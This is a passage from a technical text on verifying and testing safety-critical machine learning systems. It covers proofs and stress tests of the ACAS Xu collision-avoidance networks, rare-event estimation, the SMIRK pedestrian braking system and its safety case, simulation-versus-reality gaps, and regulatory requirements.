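In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved statements about every input in a region, including those between the table's entries. They examined an early prototype with 45 networks. Each network takes the distance, the two angles and the two speeds as inputs and contains 300 ReLU units, which return max(0, z) for an input z. In these networks, the lowest score marks the preferred advisory.

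One property concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the drone. Its input bounds are:

- 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians
- ψ ≥ 3.10 radians (almost the opposite heading)
- drone's speed ≥ 980 feet per second
- intruder's speed ≥ 960 feet per second

The output condition is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, so the network has to advise a turn. The solver looks for a counterexample, an input within these bounds for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for all infinitely many inputs in the region.

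Each ReLU unit is either active, returning its input unchanged, or inactive, returning zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which the standard simplex method can solve. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids trying most of them by letting a unit's input and output values temporarily violate the ReLU function while the algorithm corrects other values.

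In a tiny example network, two hidden units calculate max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. Suppose the solver must find an x between 0 and 1 that gives an output of at least 0.5.

1. It sets every value to 0, then raises the output to 0.5.
2. The hidden outputs must add up to 0.5, so it sets the first one to 0.5.
3. That unit's input is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so the solver raises the input to 0.5.
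4. This requires x = 0.5. The second unit then has an input of −0.5 and an output of 0, and everything agrees.

The solver never had to try both states of a unit. If the required output had been −1, the solver could have proved this impossible immediately, because neither hidden output can be negative. In the experiments, Reluplex tried both states of a unit only after repairing that unit five times.

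Katz and colleagues tested ten properties:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Held on 41, no answer on 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: advise a turn | 42 | Held on all |
| Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone: advise a turn | 42 | Held on all |
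| Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: continue it or clear the conflict | 1 | Failed |
| Four other checks of the advice in particular regions | 1 each | All held |

The 35 networks failed because the requirement was too strict. They tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, which Katz and colleagues considered acceptable. In the other failed case, the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the researchers said that retraining would address it. They could consult the table when judging failures, while the testers of steering networks had to rely on judgement alone.

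The solver can also prove an invariance relation. For three of five arbitrarily chosen inputs, Katz and colleagues proved that no change of up to 0.1 in the network's input values would alter the advisory. For the other two, the largest safe change lay between 0.025 and 0.05.

These proofs took about eight hours in total for the approaching intruder. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that newer tools settled many ACAS Xu questions in less than a minute, some in under three seconds. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues checked that the rounding errors stayed small, but acknowledged that this does not strictly guarantee a correct proof.

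### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Proving a property may do little to show that a network is safe. The property about an approaching intruder covers cases where the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at more than 1,900 feet a second. They would meet in less than a second, too soon for a turn to help, so whether they collide depends on the advice given much earlier.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that obeys every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. These assumptions rule out sensor noise and slow responses as causes of a near collision.

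The analysis divided all near collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft were converging vertically, then worked backwards from each group. A program calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks to find which of those states would have led to the required advisory. It repeated this step until no earlier state remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. If the aircraft reached that distance, the program had found a complete path from a safe start to a near collision.

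The program rounded positions, speeds and angles before passing them to the networks, which kept the number of cases finite. Bak and Tran then replayed the paths without rounding and usually found a near collision in the original system within a minute.

In one of these encounters, the drone flies at 114 feet a second (125 km/h) and the intruder comes from behind at 1,100 feet a second (about 1,200 km/h). The drone has already cleared the intruder's path, and the starting values imply that the aircraft would pass about 4,250 feet apart if the drone flew straight on. After seven seconds, the networks begin to advise right turns and continue until the aircraft are 254 feet apart, causing the kind of near collision the system is supposed to prevent. An intruder flying close to the speed of sound is unusual, but the speed is within the system's design range.

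In a second encounter, the intruder is slower, flying at 390 feet per second. Shortly before the near collision, the advice changes from weak left to strong right as the intruder's angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles mean "directly behind", so the jump is only a matter of notation, but Bak and Tran consider it a likely cause. A tester could check for this fault without simulating an encounter, by using a metamorphic relation that requires the same advice for both angles.

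For drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second, Bak and Tran obtained a proof of safety in about 32 minutes. The proof applies only to the system with rounded inputs and checks for near collisions once a second. At 964 feet a second, they found a near collision in the original system.

Their prototype networks differ from the final ones that Julian and colleagues simulated, so these results do not contradict the low simulated risk. The two studies also measure different things, and a system can cause some near collisions even if it prevents many more.

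### Adaptive stress testing

Bak and Tran could work backwards because their aircraft followed simple equations. This is rarely possible in large simulators with realistic pilots. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) instead used a learning program to search for failures. They tested prototypes of ACAS Xa, the table-based system for airliners, so their method does not depend on neural networks.

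In almost any simulator, extreme behaviour can force a collision, as when a pilot suddenly dives at another aircraft. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for the most probable path to a near collision. Let sₜ be the state of the simulation at step t and xₜ the disturbance at that step, here the way the pilots fly when they are not following an advisory. Let E be the set of states in which a near collision has occurred. The objective is to choose x₀, x₁, … so as to

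maximise Π p(xₜ | sₜ), subject to s_end ∈ E.

The probabilities come from a statistical model of air traffic based on US radar data. The learning program receives a reward at each step:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The encounter ends in a near collision | A constant R_E, zero or higher |
| The encounter ends without one | −d, where d is the closest distance |
| Any earlier step | log p(xₜ \| sₜ) |

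The logarithms turn the product into a sum, which suits a program that adds up rewards. The distance penalty shows the program which of two harmless encounters came closer to failure. If R_E is zero and distances are in feet, a near collision with a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ scores about −40, much better than an ordinary encounter in which the aircraft miss each other by 1,000 feet.

The Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, supplied ACAS Xa as a compiled program whose internal state is hidden. Lee and colleagues got around this by letting the search choose random seeds. The same seeds always produce the same disturbances, so replaying them returns the simulation to the same point. The search, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, runs as follows:

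1. Start from a fixed initial position and choose a seed at each step. If the program has tried fewer than k·N(s)^α seeds at point s, it draws a new one. Otherwise it takes the seed x with the highest value of Q(s, x) + c√(log N(s) / N(s, x)).
2. On reaching a new point, add it to the tree and complete the encounter with random seeds.
3. Add up the rewards and update Q for every seed chosen from the tree.
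4. Save the encounter if it has the best total so far, and start again.

Here N(s) counts visits to point s, N(s, x) counts how often the program has tried seed x there, and Q(s, x) is the average total reward that followed. The square root favours seeds that the program has rarely tried, and c sets how strongly. With k = 0.5, α = 0.85 and c = 100, Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 repetitions from each of 100 starting positions and found near collisions from 18 of those positions. Random sampling with the same limits on computing time found none.

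In one of the 18, two aircraft turn towards each other while ACAS Xa issues a climb advisory to the higher one. The simulated pilot takes five seconds to respond, and in that time the aircraft cross in altitude, so the pilot begins the climb from below the other aircraft. ACAS Xa later reverses the advisory, but the pilot again needs time to respond, and the near collision occurs 36 seconds into the encounter. Testing advisories one at a time would have missed it, because the first advisory was reasonable when issued.

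Other cases required the pilot to fly in an unlikely way, such as manoeuvring hard against the advisory before complying. Designers could make the system react earlier to such behaviour, but it would then give more unnecessary alerts.

Tests with three aircraft revealed a fault that was more useful to find. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and the same climb rate, so the vertical distance between them did not increase. The development team already knew of the problem and was working on it.

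Lee and colleagues also used the older system, TCAS, as a reference and searched for encounters in which it succeeds but ACAS X fails. The search found such encounters from 10 of 2,700 starting positions. When they reversed the roles, it found encounters in which only TCAS failed from 22 starting positions. This fits other simulations in which ACAS X was safer, though counts from a search are not failure rates.

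Researchers have since used adaptive stress testing on other aircraft software. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), for example, applies it to software that predicts an aircraft's path.

### What sampling, search and proof can conclude

| Method | If it finds a failure | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The share of failing runs estimates the failure rate | The rate is probably below 3/n after n runs |
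| Search | The failure is possible in the simulator, but its rate is unknown | There may be no failure, or the search may have missed it |
| Proof | The property is false | The property holds for all inputs within the stated bounds and assumptions |

A solver that runs out of time, as Reluplex did on five questions, establishes nothing either way.

Bak and Tran's comparison with random sampling shows how easily such sampling can miss a real fault. When the aircraft were also converging vertically, a batch of 1.5 million random encounters contained 0.07 near collisions on average, so about 93% of batches would contain none. For a batch with none, the 3/n bound on the near-collision rate, two in a million, would be correct but would not rule out the fault.

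A search that finds no failures does not give an upper bound on the failure rate, because the 3/n rule requires independent runs drawn from the conditions of use. In a search, each run depends on earlier ones, and all 2,000 may fall in one region where failures are unlikely. Lee and colleagues therefore left open whether near collisions were possible from the other 82 starting positions.

How often a search finds failures is equally uninformative about risk. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a self-driving truck's planning software in a simulator, with errors in the measured position of a car cutting in. Random sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. Adaptive stress testing produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, and a method that trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs did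 so in about 3%. All three methods tested the same software, so the 94.6% reflects how well the search had learned to cause collisions. The collisions found by adaptive stress testing also required much less probable errors than those found by the generative model, and they tended to follow one pattern. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that they reflect real conditions.

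### Estimating the probability of rare failures

Plain sampling needs many runs when failures are rare. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) notes that if the failure probability is p, an estimate from N runs has a relative variance of (1 − p)/(pN). Estimating p = 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 10% therefore takes about ten million runs, a figure that *SCARCE* (2026) also gives.

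Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it makes dangerous conditions more common and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws inputs from a distribution q instead of the real distribution p and calculates

p̂ = (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose a system fails only in a gust that occurs in one encounter in 10,000, and the tester puts the gust in half of 1,000 simulations. Each gusty run then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 100 runs fail, the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or 2 in 100,000. The raw failure rate of 10% would have been 5,000 times too high.

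*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a survey, describes using this method with statistical models of encounters. Choosing q well is difficult, so some methods adjust it over several rounds. If q almost never produces some kind of failure, the estimate will probably be too low, and the results will not show that anything was missed. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds error bounds that hold for a limited number of samples.

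Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare event by dividing it into stages. A near collision might require the aircraft to come within 5,000 feet, then within 2,000, and so on. If there are five stages and one in ten of the runs that reach each stage passes it, the overall probability is 0.1⁵ = 10⁻⁵, but the tester only has to estimate probabilities of about 0.1. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), companies testing automated driving already use similar techniques but struggle when a scenario has many variables.

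*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates for probabilities down to 10⁻⁵ in numerical examples. Aviation's target for airliners is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The two figures have different units, and flights have few encounters, most of which involve no conflict. Estimates for such a target also depend heavily on the traffic model. If the model makes a dangerous manoeuvre ten times too rare, running more simulations will not correct the error.

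*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) combines proof with probability by calculating lower and upper bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates a property, given a distribution of inputs. These bounds are more informative than a single counterexample, which doesn't show whether the network fails on one input in a billion or one in ten. However, they apply only to one advisory, not a whole encounter.

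### Networks that find the runway

Newer aviation networks use camera images to locate a runway and guide a landing. No table lists the right answer for every image, and a tester cannot describe "all images of a runway" by setting bounds on five numbers. Simulated images have exact labels because the program that draws the runway also has its position, but real cameras, weather and runway markings may differ from the simulated ones.

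The methods developed for collision avoidance carry over in part to runway detection. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss and Kochenderfer (2023) tested a neural runway detector by fitting a simpler model to its past successes and failures. The simpler model predicts where failures are likely, which guides further tests and importance sampling. Across their test problems, this approach estimated failure probability more accurately than other methods, with far fewer runs.

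*LARD 2.0* (2026) provides runway images for training and testing. It describes formal proofs that some landing networks tolerate limited changes to an image, and monitors that check a network's output during flight. It criticises earlier work for using private data or a single simulator and for rarely specifying the operational design domain in detail.

An error in locating the runway can affect every later step of the landing. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) therefore adds a margin to the box that a detector draws around the runway. Testers use labelled images to set the margin so that the box contains the whole runway in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. That share may be much lower in fog or at an unfamiliar airport. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues that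 held-out tests are not enough to justify using such a network and examines its internal calculations for additional evidence.

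## A pedestrian braking system tested against written safety requirements

SMIRK is a research system that brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents its code, requirements, test results and the full argument that its learned component is safe. The SMIRK team wrote down what the detector had to achieve and tested it against those requirements, because pictures of pedestrians have no table of correct answers like the one used to test the collision avoidance networks. The system runs only in a driving simulator, which labels the exact position of every pedestrian.

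### From hazards to requirements

The team identified two hazards in an initial workshop. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something else, which the team called ghost braking. Missing a pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

A single system requirement addresses both hazards: SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team divided this into two requirements for the component that recognises pedestrians. It must identify them whenever the radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision, and it must reject inputs that do not resemble its training data. To make these testable, the team added six performance requirements:

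- identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%
- miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres
- make no more than one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres
- in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, miss a pedestrian at most once
- locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres
- process at least 10 images a second

Four robustness requirements apply within 50 metres. The component must perform as required in every situation in the operational design domain, and it must identify upright pedestrians regardless of their pose, size or appearance. None of the four requirements has its own threshold.

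The 93% figure comes from an illustrative example in published safety guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that it was workable for SMIRK but did not derive it from an acceptable number of missed pedestrians. Hawkins (2025) outlines such a derivation for a stop sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. The derivation starts from the number of signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, then accounts for how many images the driving software needs to recognise a sign and the car's stopping distance. The resulting requirement is to detect the sign in 95% of images within 80 metres. Hawkins does not give the permitted number of misses, so readers cannot check the arithmetic.

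A limit per image is also hard to relate to ghost braking. At 10 images a second, one false detection per 1,000 images would mean 36 false detections an hour. The true number would be far lower because SMIRK examines images only when the radar reports an imminent collision, but calculating it requires knowing how often the radar does so.

### Operating conditions and test data

Borg and colleagues chose a deliberately narrow operational design domain. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a clearly marked single-lane country road, in clear daylight and with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

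The team generated the data by simulating eight people in 616 scenarios each. In 560 of these, the person crosses the road, in every combination of two directions, four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the other 56, the person moves along the road, towards the car or away from it. Five simple shapes, such as cones, represent objects that should not trigger braking, and each shape crosses the road in 20 scenarios.

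| Data set | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Two men and a woman in casual or business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | A man and a woman in casual or business clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | A woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

No person appears in more than one set, so this is a harder test than a random split. However, the road, weather and scenery are the same throughout, so the test does not cover unfamiliar places. Engineers who had not worked on the model ran the verification.

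### The detector and the monitor

When the radar reports an imminent collision, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a standard detection network with about 7.5 million parameters. The network draws a box around each possible pedestrian and gives each box a confidence score. SMIRK accepts boxes that score at least 0.448, a threshold the team chose using development data to keep false detections at the permitted rate.

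A detection counts as correct if the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. A badly fitting box around a real pedestrian therefore counts as a false detection, even though braking would be right.

A monitor then checks whether the detected object resembles the development images. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers (1,024 here) and builds an approximate copy from them. The autoencoder was trained to reproduce the development images, so its copies of anything unlike them should be less accurate. If the mean squared difference between original and copy exceeds 0.004, the monitor rejects the object and SMIRK does not brake.

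The team first gave the autoencoder the whole image, but the background obscured the differences between people and shapes, so the autoencoder now receives only the area around the detected object. It was still unreliable at close range, so SMIRK does not use it within 10 metres. Once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter.

### Results against the requirements

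The verification set contained 208,884 images. The table compares the detector alone with the detector and monitor together.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image runs with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

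The 96.1% understates the detector's accuracy, because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. The detector found the pedestrian in 99.9% of the images that showed one within 80 metres.

Without the monitor, SMIRK makes twice as many false detections as the requirement allows. With the monitor, it stays well below that limit but fails another requirement, which allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image runs. SMIRK had that many misses in 2.3% of runs. The verification used a limit of 3% instead. Borg and colleagues did not explain the change and concluded that SMIRK met every requirement.

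The monitor removed 307 of 330 false detections within 80 metres but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. This trade-off may be sensible, since a driver can respond to a missed pedestrian but not to ghost braking. However, no requirement limits how many extra misses the monitor may cause. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, lists how to write requirements for monitors as an open problem.

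### Results by slice

The team also reported results for eight slices. The table gives recall, the share of pedestrians that the system found.

| Slice | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| Closer than 50 m | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| 50 to 80 m | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Walking | 97.6% | 96.5% |
| Running | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| Partly outside the image | 84.0% | 78.1% |
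| Male | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Female | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Child | 93.9% | 93.6% |

The low figure for children comes almost entirely from misses more than 80 metres away, beyond the range of the requirements, where a child fills only a few pixels. Within 80 metres, SMIRK with its monitor found the child in 99.4% of images.

Pedestrians partly outside the image are a more serious weakness. They appear in only 1,031 images, about 0.5% of the total, so they barely affect the overall score. The detector missed 165 of them, or 16%, and the miss rate rises to 22% with the monitor. The limit within 50 metres is 7%. The detector also missed 165 pedestrians within 50 metres, which suggests that every close-range miss involved a person at the edge of the picture. Under the robustness requirements, SMIRK must perform as required in every situation, so it fails them on a literal reading. Borg and colleagues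 recorded the problem in a log of known errors but did not count it as a failure. It may have little effect if the person is fully visible a moment later, but someone who steps out close to the car also appears first at the edge.

The monitor added 2,762 misses within 50 metres, 2,546 of them in the male slice. The only man in the verification set is the construction worker. The monitor was trained on three adults in ordinary clothes, so it may have rejected him because of his work clothes. Because SMIRK ignores a rejected object for the rest of the encounter, one wrong rejection could prevent it from braking for him at all. The team counted images rather than encounters, so its results do not show how often this would happen.

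### Testing the whole braking system

Borg and colleagues then tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian as soon as the radar reported an imminent collision, and never for a shape. It avoided a collision in 23 of the 25 pedestrian scenarios. The system also passed all 38 scenarios when the team repeated them with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings.

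In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to about 3 metres a second. In the other, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres ahead, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres a second before hitting her. Both tests passed because they required SMIRK to brake, not to avoid the collision. The second result is puzzling because the car and the woman would take about a second to meet, and a second of hard braking should slow the car by several metres a second.

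The evidence on ghost braking is weaker than the number of images suggests, because the verification images of shapes came from 40 scenarios and images within a scenario are nearly identical. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real encounters, 40 without an error would only show, by the 3/n rule, that the error rate is probably below 7.5%.

### Combinatorial testing

The pedestrian tests vary six conditions: starting side, distance, appearance, walking speed, direction and car speed. These allow 2,430 combinations, but the team ran only 25. They chose them with combinatorial testing, which aims to cover every pair of settings instead of every full combination.

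Suppose a tester has 10 conditions, A to J, each either on or off. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has four settings (both on, both off, or either one on alone), which makes 180 pairs of settings. One test covers 45 of them at once. Six tests are enough to cover all 180:

| Test | Conditions switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
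| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Each condition is on in three of the last five tests, and no two conditions are on in the same three. Any two sets of three tests out of five share at least one test, so every pair of conditions is on together at least once. Because the sets differ, each condition in a pair is also on in at least one test where the other is off. Both are off in test 1.

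These tests can miss a fault that needs three conditions at once. If A is darkness, B is rain and J is a child, no test shows a child in the rain at night. Three on-or-off conditions have eight combinations, so six tests leave at least two combinations untested for every group of three conditions. A single pass is also weak evidence about a learned model. If a detector misses half of all children in the rain, one test with a child in the rain has an even chance of passing.

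The method also depends on choosing the right conditions and covering them properly. Borg and colleagues say their 25 scenarios cover every pair of settings, but 25 scenarios cannot do this, because six appearances and five directions alone make 30 pairs. The listed scenarios cover 21 of those 30. The child and the construction worker never move straight towards the car, and someone else does so in only one scenario, the unexplained collision. The shape scenarios include no stationary object and none that starts in the middle of the road, although the team had listed both settings.

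Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, apply the same idea to images. They label images by conditions such as weather and lighting, find missing combinations, and collect or generate images to fill the gaps. In both case studies, stop signs and railway tracks, measured performance fell on the enlarged test sets. They also used other methods to find difficult images, so better coverage may not explain the whole fall. Someone must also remove unlikely combinations, such as a sunny scene with snow and a rainbow.

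### The safety case and its assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. SMIRK's follows AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages:

1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet.
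2. Turn them into performance and robustness requirements for the model.
3. Write requirements for the data and collect data that meet them.
4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Have independent testers check every safety requirement on data the developers have not seen.
6. Install the model in the full system and test it there.

At each stage, developers break a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence. The claim that a model meets a requirement, for example, rests on the test results, the independence of the testers and the suitability of the test data. SMIRK's safety case contains 34 documents, even though it covers only one pedestrian on an empty road. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to models that learn by trial and error.

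This structure makes an argument easier to check, but the argument can still be wrong. The limit on five-image runs is 1% in one SMIRK document and 3% in another, and readers can find the discrepancy because the team published both. AMLAS also lists DeepXplore and DeepTest as possible sources of evidence and compares their neuron coverage to code coverage, which later experiments gave reason to doubt.

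The argument depends on several assumptions. AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct and leaves the proof to a wider safety case. It also requires evidence that the test platform represents the real one, but does not explain how to provide it. SMIRK largely avoids this problem because its intended platform is the simulator. RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains the code, says the project assumes full compliance with ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics and software, and provides no assurance for outside software tools. RISE also forbids the use of SMIRK in a real vehicle.

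Moving SMIRK to a real car would require new data and new tests. The simulated scenes contain little besides the road and one person or shape, so the detector has never had to distinguish a pedestrian from a tree, a sign or an animal. The simulated pedestrians also all produce the same radar signal, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signals might have changed the results.

### Do simulated failures recur in reality?

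If a simulator is easier than the real world, a system may pass in simulation and fail on the road. Engineers may also spend time on failures that are caused by faults in the simulator and would never occur outside it. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and the real world. Most tried to reduce the differences, but only 61 used more than one kind of measure, such as image similarity together with driving behaviour. More realistic images alone do not show that a test would have the same result on a road.

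*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) compares how Baidu's Apollo software handled the same scenarios in simulation and in a real car on a test track. In eight track runs of two scenarios that had failed in simulation, the car behaved unsafely five times and once hit the test pedestrian. In scenarios that had been safe or only just safe in simulation, it stayed safe in 93.3% of track runs.

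The simulator therefore identified real dangers, but eight runs give only a rough estimate of how often it does so. The 95% confidence interval for five out of eight is about 24% to 91%. The simulated distances were also unreliable. In one scenario, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track. In another, the closest distance varied between 3 and 14 metres across repeated track runs, so a single track run is not a reliable reference either.

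Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to find out which part of a simulation causes the differences. They drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and compared four set-ups:

| Set-up | What the driving software sees | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | Simulated images | Simulated car |
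| Vehicle in the loop | Simulated images | Real car |
| Mixed reality | Real images with virtual obstacles added | Real car |
| Real test | Real images | Real car |

Differences in what the sensors recorded affected driving more than differences in how the car moved did. Mixed reality came closest to the real tests and was the only alternative that reproduced the real failures. This suggests that putting SMIRK's simulated pedestrians into real camera images would be useful next, although a model car in a room may not behave like a full-sized car on a road.

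Testers can also look for matching scenes in existing recordings. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that takes a failure scenario from simulation, searches labelled real data for images that fit it, and checks whether the model fails on those too. This requires no new driving, but it works only if somebody has already recorded the scene. Dangerous scenes are rare, so the search may find few matches.

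Some simulators give different results when the same test is repeated. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), a paper on the test-selection tool SDC-Scissor, reports that 1% to 5% of its simulated driving tests gave inconsistent results, depending on how a failure was defined. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) explains that a fixed random seed should make runs identical, but that runs in several common simulators still vary considerably, partly because the simulators run many processes at once.

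*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in more than one simulator and prioritizing results on which the simulators agree. This should remove many errors specific to one simulator, but not errors they all share, such as fog that is too easy to see through. Repeating each test several times and reporting how often it fails would address random variation more directly.

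### What the rules require

None of the main rules for pre-release testing sets a figure like SMIRK's 93%. Developers choose their own measures and limits and must justify them. The rules differ mainly in how much developers must find out about where a model fails.

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian. Developers must test known hazardous scenarios, look for unknown ones and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This resembles testing by slice, though the standard does not prescribe the slices, and it includes testing robustness to conditions such as poor visibility when they could cause a hazard. Sahu and Carlan note that the standard requires data that approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on collecting them.

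ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for AI in road vehicles. According to Hawkins, every test of an AI component must have pass/fail criteria. Developers must derive tests with suitable methods, such as dividing inputs into groups that the system should treat alike and testing values at the boundaries. They must also report any part of the input space where the system does not meet its safety requirements. Under this rule, SMIRK's developers would have to report its weakness with partly visible pedestrians to the engineers responsible for the rest of the car. Both ISO documents are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them.

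In Hawkins's example of a robustness test, a stop sign detector must achieve a mean average precision (a combined score for finding, classifying and locating signs) of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and other conditions. The chosen model meets this requirement until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. Hawkins also wants the detector to spot signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver, but the published result includes no human drivers, so it doesn't show whether the detector meets that standard.

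Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them before release against measures and thresholds fixed in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Neither article requires separate results for each slice of the data or a particular robustness test, although Article 13 requires the instructions to include performance for specific groups of people where appropriate. Cars and aircraft come under separate EU safety laws, so these articles do not apply to them directly.

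The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Developers should check the amended law before relying on either set of dates.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the most extensive recommendations on slices. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices recommends reporting performance, with confidence intervals, for relevant groups of patients, and checking whether results stay consistent under different conditions of use, such as different scanners. FDA guidance is not binding on manufacturers, even when final, but a company that ignores it may have to justify its approach when it seeks approval.

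In aviation, the detailed rules are still being developed. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes an early concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) as the agency's first usable guidance for machine learning that assists people. EASA widened the guidance in 2024 and proposed more detailed specifications in November 2025. It asks developers to show that their data cover the operational design domain and that the trained model remains stable when inputs change slightly or conditions become difficult. Robustness testing is therefore an explicit part of the evidence, but EASA does not prescribe a fixed set of slices. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, on how to develop and verify learned components. The standard covers the development process, while each aircraft's own safety assessment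 still determines the required level of performance.

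## Hospital risk models tested with invented critical patients

SMIRK's developers could place a simulated pedestrian wherever they needed one. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) similarly created the patients they needed to test models that predict death in hospital. They replaced some of the vital signs in real intensive care records with dangerous values and checked whether the models raised an alarm. The models often failed to raise one. But many of the invented patients could not exist, so some of the failures are hard to interpret.

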